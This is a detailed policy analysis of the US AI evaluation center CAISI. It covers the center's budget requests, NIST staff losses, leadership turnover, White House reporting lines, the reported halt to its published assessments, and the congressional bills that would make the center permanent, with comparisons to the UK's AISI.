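Obernolte thinks the $20 million in his own bill is too little. When the science committee considered the bill in June, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he explained that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources pointed to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Both explanations could be true. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the science committee, supported a higher figure but didn't want the funding level to hold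 up the bill.

In July Obernolte told Kratsios that the need would be "closer to $100 million a year", but he hasn't published a breakdown. The draft Great American AI Act gives the same figure, but it isn't independent support because he wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That amount would give CAISI slightly more funding than AISI, which is a reasonable target if the United States wants a similar range of work. Spending that much next year is harder to defend, because an office of perhaps 25 people would have to handle ten times as much money.

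Kratsios agreed that more money would help but, in FedScoop's account, didn't endorse a number. The administration had already asked for $27 million in April. NIST describes this as an existing base of $11 million plus an increase of $16.053 million. The base is $1 million higher than the $10 million appropriation, apparently because NIST has added its AI programme's entire $947,000 inflation adjustment. The appropriation, the adjustment and the increase add up to exactly $27 million.

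NIST would spend about $11 million of the requested increase on rapid testing and $5 million on research and published evaluations. (The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), confuses the $11 million base with the $11 million for testing.) The request measures CAISI's success by the number of reports it publishes. About two months after the request, White House officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing them. Congress might reasonably ask whether the administration still wants the $5 million and what it would use the money for.

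CAISI was an exception in a budget that would cut most of NIST's programmes. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered the center up to $15 million, less than the president proposed. NIST would also have to use that money to run a grant programme on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. CAISI's testing budget would therefore grow by less than the $5 million increase that the $15 million figure implies, and might not grow at all if the grants were large.

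None of this has become law. The Senate's appropriations chair released her own version of the spending bill in November, but the full Senate hadn't passed any of its 2027 spending bills by 24 November, Akin reports. The White House budget office has since asked Congress for the exceptions it would want in a stopgap spending bill lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If Congress passes that bill, half the fiscal year will be over before CAISI can count on an increase.

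### How each source of money creates a dependence

An evaluation body funded by annual appropriations, as CAISI mostly is, depends on politicians. This is healthy in one sense, since voters can hold politicians to account, but the money often arrives late. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains that agencies working under a stopgap may slow hiring and long-term commitments, and generally can't start new programmes. In a shutdown they have to send some employees home. Politicians can also punish an office for an unwelcome finding by leaving its budget flat, without mentioning the finding.

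Multi-year funding protects against some of this. According to Mondaq, activities with multi-year funding may continue through a shutdown. A body with a five-year budget can also offer a researcher a five-year job. The protection weakens as the funding nears its end, when the body has to please whoever decides on the renewal. A one-time award, like the one from the modernization fund, is much better suited to a one-time purchase, such as a test range or secure computers, than to salaries.

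Fees could raise far more. The US Patent and Trademark Office, which is also part of the Commerce Department, expects to collect about $5.2 billion in fees in 2027, more than 500 times CAISI's appropriation. But inventors must use the Patent Office to get a patent, while testing with CAISI is voluntary. If CAISI charged for each test, a developer could save money by refusing one, and the center would have the same reason as a private evaluator to keep its customers happy.

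A compulsory levy would work better, because a developer would pay the same amount whether or not it liked its results. Congress could base the levy on revenue or on the computing power a company uses for training. But the body's income would still depend on a very small industry. If five companies split a $100 million levy equally, losing one would cut that income by $20 million. Politicians would also still have influence over the funding. Even the Patent Office's fees pass through the annual spending bill, where the House Appropriations Committee recommends how much of them the office may use.

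Developers provide the cheapest help, by giving evaluators free use of their models or donating computing. On the estimate above, free computing for seven tests would save CAISI up to $3 million, almost a third of its appropriation. But the donor can stop at any time, and its competitors may wonder whether it got gentler treatment. The donor may also be able to see the test questions if the evaluators run them on its machines. Evaluators can limit this dependence by paying the normal price for computing and publishing a list of anything they get for free.

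I would pay CAISI's core team from a regular multiyear appropriation and use one-time awards for test ranges and equipment. A levy makes most sense if Congress also makes testing compulsory, because under a voluntary system companies would be funding tests they could still refuse.

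## What have budget cuts and staff losses done to them?

Almost all the evidence is American. In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, and that this would leave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, "gutted". Less than two weeks later the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people at NIST. Figures for "cuts" differ greatly depending on whether they count savings the administration proposed, savings Congress enacted, people the government dismissed, or people who left for other reasons.

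| | NIST as a whole | CAISI and its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts proposed | 497 staff in February 2025, according to unnamed sources; $325 million from the 2026 budget | Much of the staff, by some accounts of the February plan |
| Cuts enacted | $13 million from research in 2026 | None; still up to $10 million |
| Staff dismissed | 73 in March 2025 | No public figure; probably few testers |
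| All departures | More than 700 in 2025 | No public figure; three directors since February 2025 |

### The dismissals of early 2025

The February plan targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and are easier to dismiss. Those targeted included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff running the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), so it would have lost about one in seven.

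The institute was at greater risk than the rest of NIST because it was so new. Axios pointed out that most of its staff were still on probation, and Meyer thought the plan might end the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

Critics argued that the government would save very little and lose people who were hard to replace. They were right about the savings, since the institute's $10 million was about 1% of NIST's research budget. The newest employees were the specialists the government had only just managed to recruit. A federal hiring drive had brought in 250 people with AI skills by October 2024, and Lawfare warned that the planned dismissals jeopardized that effort. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, told Axios that even an administration with a different AI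 policy would be better off keeping the technical staff who could carry it out.

The dismissals on 3 March were much smaller than planned. Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) both report that 73 people lost their jobs, about 15% of the number first reported. According to Axios, 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none of the 73 were technical staff. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and neither gives a figure for the institute. It may have lost some administrators or policy staff, but nothing suggests that it lost many testers that day.

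Neither report explains why the number fell so far. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office couldn't order other agencies to dismiss people, which may have made officials more careful. But one dismissed employee complained that NIST didn't seem to think the ruling applied to it. The outcome was roughly what Secreto had suggested. The department kept the institute and changed its name and mission in June 2025.

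### How many people NIST has lost

Far more people left NIST in 2025 than the government dismissed. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) uses federal personnel data to show that more than 700 people left that year and that the workforce shrank by 17%. A 17% drop from 3,400 would leave about 2,800 people.

Only about 80 of them took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which paid people their full salary for some months if they agreed to leave. The data show no completed layoffs at NIST beyond the probationary dismissals. Even if none of the 73 dismissals was reversed, the dismissals and deferred resignations together account for only about a fifth of the departures. The others retired, resigned or left in some other way, and some of them would have left in any year.

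NIST could have replaced many of them in an ordinary year, but the administration froze federal hiring in January 2025. Zhang found that new staff made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any science agency she examined. The freeze probably shrank NIST more than the dismissals did, though it attracted less attention.

The losses were also uneven. Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said the lab had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If the lab hired almost nobody in that time, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff.

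No comparable figures exist for CAISI. AP reported in November 2026 that the center "has experienced departures", but did not say how many people left or what jobs they held. The jobs matter because losing two administrators would affect the center very differently from losing two of the people who build its biology tests.

### What the administration asked for and what Congress enacted

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asked for $832 million, $325 million less than Congress had provided for 2025. It would have cut research funding by $150 million and research posts by 579, from 2,793 to 2,214. Some of the 579 posts were already vacant, so fewer people than that would have lost their jobs.

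The document compares its request with 2024 instead of 2025, which makes the total cut look like $628 million. The extra $303 million was for one-off projects that members of Congress had added in 2024, and most of it would not have paid for NIST's own research.

Even this budget didn't clearly threaten CAISI, because it listed AI among the priorities that NIST wanted to protect. Congress rejected most of the cuts in any case. A House subcommittee voted to raise NIST's budget by nearly $123 million, as MeriTalk reported, and the final law for 2026 was more generous still. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out the figures for NIST's advisory committee:

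| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and technical services | 857 | 707 | 844 |
| Help for manufacturers | 212 | 37 | 212 |
| Repair and upkeep of buildings | 88 | 88 | 128 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 0 | 663 |
| Total | 1,157 | 832 | 1,847 |

The total rose by 60%, but nearly all of the increase went to the projects in the fourth row. NIST's research money fell by about $13 million, or 1.5%. Stine called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

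NIST lost about a sixth of its staff while its research budget barely changed. Congress can refuse to cut an agency's budget, but that doesn't oblige the administration to fill the agency's vacancies.

### Can a small office escape its parent's cuts?

A small office can come through large cuts at its parent agency almost untouched if the parent wants to protect it. Congress cut $13 million from NIST's research, more than CAISI's whole appropriation of $10 million. But CAISI kept its money. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST planned to protect its work on critical and emerging technology, which includes AI, and to spread the loss across other areas.

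The administration's 2027 budget request follows the same pattern. It would cut NIST's total by 54% but raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. Two-thirds of the NIST cut comes from dropping the one-off projects. A large cut to NIST therefore doesn't mean that CAISI will lose a similar share of its testers.

The argument is right about CAISI's own budget but leaves out what the center gets from the rest of NIST. The same 2027 request would cut NIST's work on biotechnology by a third, to $38 million, according to the House Science Committee. CAISI tests whether models can help people make biological weapons, and NIST's biologists are obvious people to ask for advice. The center also presumably needs other parts of NIST to recruit people, buy equipment and keep its computers secure, and its protected budget would be of limited use if it couldn't get permission to hire.

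### Who has led CAISI?

Turnover among CAISI's leaders is better documented than losses among its testers. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in February 2025, shortly before the press reported the plan to dismiss probationary staff. CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026.

The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into his tenure. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that, publicly, a Commerce Department official only thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. She describes him as still being onboarded when the department chose his successor. Both accounts could be true, since a new official may still be onboarding in the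 first week.

MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards the company. No official has confirmed on the record that Anthropic was the reason. His work there was a prominent part of his career, so the White House may have known about it all along and objected late.

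If the reported reason is correct, it will make recruitment harder. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to test their most advanced models, and a candidate from any of those companies must now consider whether a political quarrel could end the job within a week. An administration may reasonably worry about an evaluator's loyalty to a former employer. It could keep that person out of decisions about the company, though this would be awkward for a director.

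Chris Fall replaced Burns in late April. He hadn't come from an AI company, but he had run a government research office, the Energy Department's Office of Science, during Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without giving a public reason, according to Morris in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This is plausible, since Raman had taken office on 30 June. But the department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", and AP found the post still unfilled on 8 November, which suggests that the handover was not well planned, even if it was planned.

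Raman became CAISI's acting director while continuing to run NIST, which had gone without a permanent director since the start of 2025. A part-time acting director can keep the tests going, but will find it harder to make long-term commitments, such as a three-year programme of biology tests, or to defend the center in arguments with the White House. In October Reuters relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House, which could leave the office with even fewer experienced people.

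### Looking for damage in the center's work

If CAISI has the 16 testers assumed in the funding estimate, losing four would reduce its in-depth tests from about seven a year to five or six. It would probably still test the better-known models, but do fewer tests of smaller developers' models and fewer repeat tests of updated models.

CAISI's published reports don't show such a decline. Its predecessor published two reports on named models before the planned dismissals of February 2025, and CAISI published five between September 2025 and July 2026, after most of NIST's losses. This increase is weak evidence that the losses did no harm, because a new office needs time to start producing results, and all five later reports were on Chinese open-weight models, which are easier to obtain.

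NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is a single running total, so it doesn't show whether the pace rose or fell. AISI's published work grew more detailed over the same period, and in 2026 AISI reported findings on at least five named American models.

Short-staffed evaluators may also spend less time on each model. They might run fewer tasks, repeat them less often or skip the expert probing that follows the automated tests. CAISI used 19 benchmarks in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and nine in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the first report also covered safeguards and the second didn't, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Outsiders can't tell which evaluation was more thorough without knowing how many staff hours went into each.

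AISI gives outsiders more information, since it disclosed how long it took to build the Zero Energy network. Its larger staff makes it easier to assign people to build a test that won't produce a result for months.

#### Expertise and the encryption backlog

Losing a few experienced testers could matter more than the total number of departures. These testers know which tasks models have probably memorised, which scoring programs break, and when a surprisingly low score means that someone has set up the model badly, and much of this isn't written down.

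CAISI still seems to have a good deal of this knowledge. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, and it continued to publish technical guidance in the autumn. This suggests that it kept some expertise, but doesn't show who had left or what the remaining staff could no longer do.

Better evidence comes from another part of NIST, a programme that checks the encryption in products the government buys. CyberScoop reports that its last 30 validations took an average of 348 days. Staff used to review hundreds of pages by hand, and the programme has tried to automate some of that work. Its backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026.

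David Hawes, who manages the programme, said that it had made progress "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the backlog would have been much shorter if those people had stayed. The size of the backlog alone therefore doesn't show the harm done by the losses. Similarly, CAISI's output could have risen and still fallen short of what a full staff would have produced.

#### Relations with developers

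Developers might take an evaluation body less seriously if its leaders keep leaving. A company that hands over an unreleased model has to trust the body's staff to protect its secrets, and each new director may want to renegotiate the terms. When staff leave, the body also loses some of the practical knowledge that makes a partnership work, such as which engineer can fix a problem with access.

The companies kept working with CAISI after Burns's removal. Less than two weeks later, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two sides had probably negotiated most of the terms before he left, so the announcement is better evidence that the companies stayed interested through the losses of 2025 than that the change of director didn't worry them. In June OpenAI called for the center to have more resources, which suggests it saw some value in the testing.

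The most worrying sign comes from system cards. In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but the 2026 cards that Transformer compared credited findings to AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have been finding less or finding it later, or its findings may have stayed private, and two cards aren't enough to tell. If the next several cards show the same pattern, coincidence will be a less likely explanation.

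CAISI also appears to have lost influence within the government. When the White House launched the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse in July, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The center was reportedly still testing frontier models that month, so it appears to have kept its basic function.

#### Reliance on companies' own tests

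A government with too few testers has to rely more on what developers report about their own models. A company can choose easy tasks, stop testing once it has a reassuring result, or describe a serious weakness in mild language. Government staff may spot some of this in the company's report, but they can't rerun the tests without enough people.

One way to measure this reliance is to count the new American models that have a published government result alongside the developer's own. CAISI appears to have published no such results, so Americans who want a government finding about a particular American model often have to read a British one. This gap predates the 2026 changes of director, so those changes can't have created it.

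Officials may be better informed than the public, because CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and model testing. When the American center can't run a test itself, it can use AISI's results instead of relying on the companies' own. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it means that what the United States knows about its own companies' products depends partly on another country's budget.

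### Did the losses cause CAISI's public output to fall?

The effect of staff losses is hard to isolate because so much else changed. Most of NIST's staff losses came in 2025, the year Lutnick gave the institute a new mission with more emphasis on foreign models. Burns was removed less than two months before officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. An evaluation can take weeks, so any damage from his removal would have begun to appear in reports at about the time the reports stopped. CAISI also hasn't published the staff numbers needed to compare 2024 with 2026.

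AISI also got a new name and a narrower focus in February 2025, and it has changed its leader at least twice since that summer, but it kept publishing its findings. A new mission and new leaders therefore don't necessarily stop an evaluation body from publishing. But AISI had far more money and staff than CAISI, and no known instruction to stop publishing, so the comparison can't show how much CAISI would have published with its old leaders or a bigger team.

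The reported instruction in June 2026 explains the end of CAISI's regular assessments much better than the loss of staff does. A shortage of staff would normally make reports shorter, later or less frequent over several months. CAISI published a detailed assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, more than a year after the dismissals, and its regular assessments stopped after the instruction. The staff losses may still have reduced the number or quality of the tests that CAISI runs in private.

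## What would protect an evaluation body's independence?

No law gave CAISI the right to publish its assessments, so officials who wanted the reports to stop in June 2026 didn't have to change the law. Independence consists of several separate protections, and outsiders can check at least five of them.

| Question | CAISI on paper | CAISI in 2026, as reported | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The Commerce Department | The White House had a director removed after four days | The government |
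| To whom do staff report? | NIST's director | Three senior officials are to answer to two White House officials | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Who can stop a publication? | No public rule | White House officials | AISI follows its own policy, but no statute stops a minister from overruling it |
| Who controls the budget? | Congress, year by year | Congress, year by year | Ministers |
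| Can developers withdraw access? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CAISI is part of NIST, and in 2025 the Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission simply by issuing a statement. AP's November report, which appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), therefore overstates CAISI's independence when it calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

Each protection is weak without the others. A director with the right to publish will use it cautiously if a superior can dismiss her, and even a director who can't be dismissed needs money to run tests. Access to models is a different kind of problem because the pressure comes from companies. A body free of political interference could still be lenient with a developer whose next model it wants to test.

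### Answering to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The report cited a White House official, according to the Reuters summary published by CNA, and didn't name the three. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center.

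AP gave a slightly different account a month later. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report "informally" to a White House office, and AP described the conversations as ongoing. The two reports probably describe the same arrangement at different stages. Neither cites a published order, so it isn't clear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

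An informal reporting line may be worse for accountability than a formal one. NIST's director would still be officially responsible for decisions that someone else was making, and Congress wouldn't know whom to question. Records could also become harder to get. The government cited an exemption that covers presidential communications when it withheld its framework for testing models, and officials who work closely with the White House will produce more such communications.

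The administration justified the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. This is plausible, given how little CAISI's tests seem to have influenced the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The center also has a role in the administration's testing framework, so its leaders need to talk to the officials who run it. But they could meet with those officials without changing whom they answer to.

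In AP's story, which La Nación carries in full as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make AI policy. None of the critics cites a finding that officials altered. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders couldn't compare an altered finding with the original if CAISI had published neither. Cairncross is also one of the officials who reportedly told the center to stop publishing, so the same person could supervise the staff and decide what the public sees.

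Others told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios's call for more resources in July, reported by FedScoop, gives this view some support. In January, though, he had said the center should focus on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He may have changed his mind as models improved, but a powerful patron can also change what a small office works on.

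### What four proposals in Congress would change

Four proposals would write the center into law. Jay Obernolte sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act and drafted the much longer Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wrote the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

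| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the center | Commerce Secretary appoints, through NIST's director | No separate head specified; NIST's director sets the center up | NIST's director or a designee | Commerce Secretary appoints |
| Must it test models? | Yes, American and foreign | Yes, using public or volunteered information | No, testing is optional | Yes, American and foreign |
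| Must it publish evaluations? | No, the director may | No, but it may release aggregated information | No | The official summary lists no such duty |
| Must developers give it access? | No | No | No | No, but large ones must hire a licensed auditor |
| Status in early December 2026 | Through committee | Introduced, not law | Introduced, not law | Split into separate bills |

None of the clauses on the center's head limits the grounds for dismissing that person. NIST's director is already running CAISI part-time, and Lieu's bill comes close to making that arrangement permanent. One advantage of the arrangement is that the Senate has to confirm NIST's director.

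The AI Security and Innovation Act is the clearest about publication. The House Science Committee's text, under the heading "Optional publication", lets the director release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This would at least make clear who decides. But the director could publish nothing for five years, even at the White House's request, and still comply.

The bill does require some disclosure. The center would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the June executive order leaves the equivalent threshold to the NSA's director. The Commerce Secretary would also have to send two congressional committees a yearly report comparing American systems with those of foreign adversaries and describing new abilities that could affect national security. This is much better than nothing, but the Secretary would write the report, it could leave out individual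 models, and the bill doesn't require anyone to make it public.

#### Who owns a test result?

All three introduced bills include provisions meant to reassure companies, which may limit what the center can tell everyone else. Under Obernolte's bill, information from a developer can't become public without the developer's consent, and governments can't use it to regulate the company's related activity. That gives developers less reason to withdraw access, but the text doesn't settle whether a test result is the center's own work or information from the company. If the center found that an unreleased model's safeguards failed half the time, it would have the better argument that the score was its own work, since it ran the test. But the company could fairly reply that it had supplied the model only for a confidential evaluation.

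The Senate bill goes further by letting companies decide which of their material is confidential and allowing only the company and the center to see it. Read literally, this would stop CAISI from showing the material to the NSA or CISA. The center could release "aggregated, deidentified information", so it could publish something like AISI's trends report. But a developer might be able to block a report that named its model.

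None of these rules would protect a Chinese model that anyone can download, so both bills could write into law an imbalance in what CAISI publishes. It has named weaknesses in Chinese models much more often than in American ones.

Lieu's bill requires the center to follow federal policies on scientific integrity and to let employees, outside researchers and members of the public report violations confidentially and anonymously. This is the provision aimed most directly at altered findings, and it would help a tester whose supervisor had changed a score. But the bill has no rule about releasing evaluations, so the provision might not help much if the supervisor accepted the score and withheld the report.

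### Licensing private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would also give CAISI power over private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out the system:

- A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor.
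- The auditor checks whether the developer is following the plan and whether the plan is good enough. The developer must give it sufficient access to company materials.
- The auditor reports to CAISI. State attorneys general can choose to receive every report as well.
- CAISI can revoke a licence if an auditor has failed to stay independent, uses obsolete methods or breaks the rules.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, developers could no longer refuse all outside scrutiny, but they could still refuse CAISI's own tests. The center would assess AI systems using auditors' reports and public or volunteered information. According to Transformer, developers wouldn't have to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

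Auditors would still want to please the companies that hire them, and the threat of losing a licence is meant to offset this. But the official who could revoke licences would answer to the Commerce Secretary, who could pressure the center to punish an auditor for an unwelcome report or to protect a friendly auditor. Sending copies of audits to state attorneys general is probably the better safeguard, because a White House that wanted to suppress an audit would have to persuade officials in several states, some of them political opponents, to stay quiet about it.

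The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July to carry this part of the draft forward, would take licensing away from CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license auditors, receive incident reports and write the rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official too.

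The White House has also shown interest in auditors. Scott Kupor, a leader of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still check their work. He said the government wouldn't simply take companies' word that they had tested their products, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government would still need its own testers to check the auditors' work.

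### What happens to the bills in January?

The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, Roll Call reports. Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), though Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

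On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions to the FRONTIER Act, which has not yet had a vote. The revisions would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes when Politico reported on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she hadn't released the full text.

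The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. June's unanimous vote would have no legal effect on the new bill, though it would still be a good sign of support.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and could add a requirement that the center publish its reports. But a bill needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate). In January, Kratsios called writing the center into law an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda, so Trump might well sign a bill that only made the center permanent. He would have less reason to sign one that also stopped his officials from withholding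 its reports.

### What a statute can and can't prevent

Obernolte's main argument for codifying the center is continuity. In January he called it unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" for the same work. A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the center or rewriting its whole mission with a press release. It would also make jobs there look more secure. Under his bill, the center's director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy, which would solve some of the coordination problem without moving staff.

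A statute protects much less well against neglect. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the Secretary three months after enactment to appoint a director, but it sets no penalty for missing that deadline and no deadline for filling later vacancies. By November, CAISI had already been without a director for longer than the bill would allow for the first appointment. Congress can also authorise money for the center and then not provide it.

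*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism of the newer bill, which relies heavily on a new Under Secretary but creates the position in a single line of the definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete several sets of rules. An administration that disliked the law could appoint someone, provide few staff and miss the deadlines.

A legal term of office may not protect an evaluation body's director. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, although the law sets a four-year term for the post. A law that allows dismissal only for specified reasons could fail in court, as the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics kept publishing job figures under an acting head, which suggests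 that an established publication schedule can survive the loss of a director. Congress might therefore do better to protect the schedule than the director.

Statutes can also expire. Lieu's bill would end the center's legal basis after six years, and Obernolte's after five. If Congress had passed Obernolte's bill in December 2026, the center's statute would have lapsed in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

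### AISI has no statute either

AISI has hardly more formal protection than CAISI. It is part of a government department, and ministers created it, renamed it and could close it without a vote in Parliament. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a Financial Times conference that legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which does public work at some distance from ministers, and make developers' voluntary agreements legally binding. Two years later, AISI is still part of the department and the agreements are still voluntary.

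In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee proposed a milder answer to the access problem. It was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, and wanted the government to name any company that refused and publish the company's reasons. Ministers could do this without new legislation, though it might damage relations with a developer whose cooperation they still needed.

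AISI has kept publishing named results despite its weak legal position, so the lack of a statute alone can't explain why CAISI's reports stopped. The British arrangement depends on ministers continuing to show restraint, and a new government could end it as quickly as the White House ended CAISI's regular assessments. An arm's-length body's appointments and reporting lines would be better protected, but it would still need government money.

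### The case against strong independence

Elected officials are responsible for national security, and voters can remove them if they handle it badly, but voters can't remove the director of a testing center. If an independent director published a finding that helped an attacker, the president would get the blame without having had any say. Security officials may also know things that evaluators don't, for example, that a hostile group is already trying to exploit a weakness the evaluators have found.

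This is a good argument for letting elected officials decide what to do about a dangerous model and, in some cases, delay a publication, but a poor one for letting them decide what the test found. A minister who wants to allow a risky model onto the market can say that the benefits outweigh the risk and take responsibility for that. If she can change or hide the test result, voters cannot judge her decision.

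Another objection is that duties written into law go out of date. The draft Great American AI Act defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and those models would fall outside the definition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, made a similar point about a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

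Congress can avoid most of this by writing the duty to report into law and leaving the choice of tests to the center. The AI Security and Innovation Act already lets officials update its definition of covered systems. Its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January, and they could strengthen it then with two fairly small changes. One would require the director to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days of the model's release. The Commerce Secretary could still withhold part of it, such as a dangerous finding, but only by giving Congress a signed reason and a date for reconsidering. The other change would require the companies' consent only for trade secrets and similar material, not for the center's own scores.
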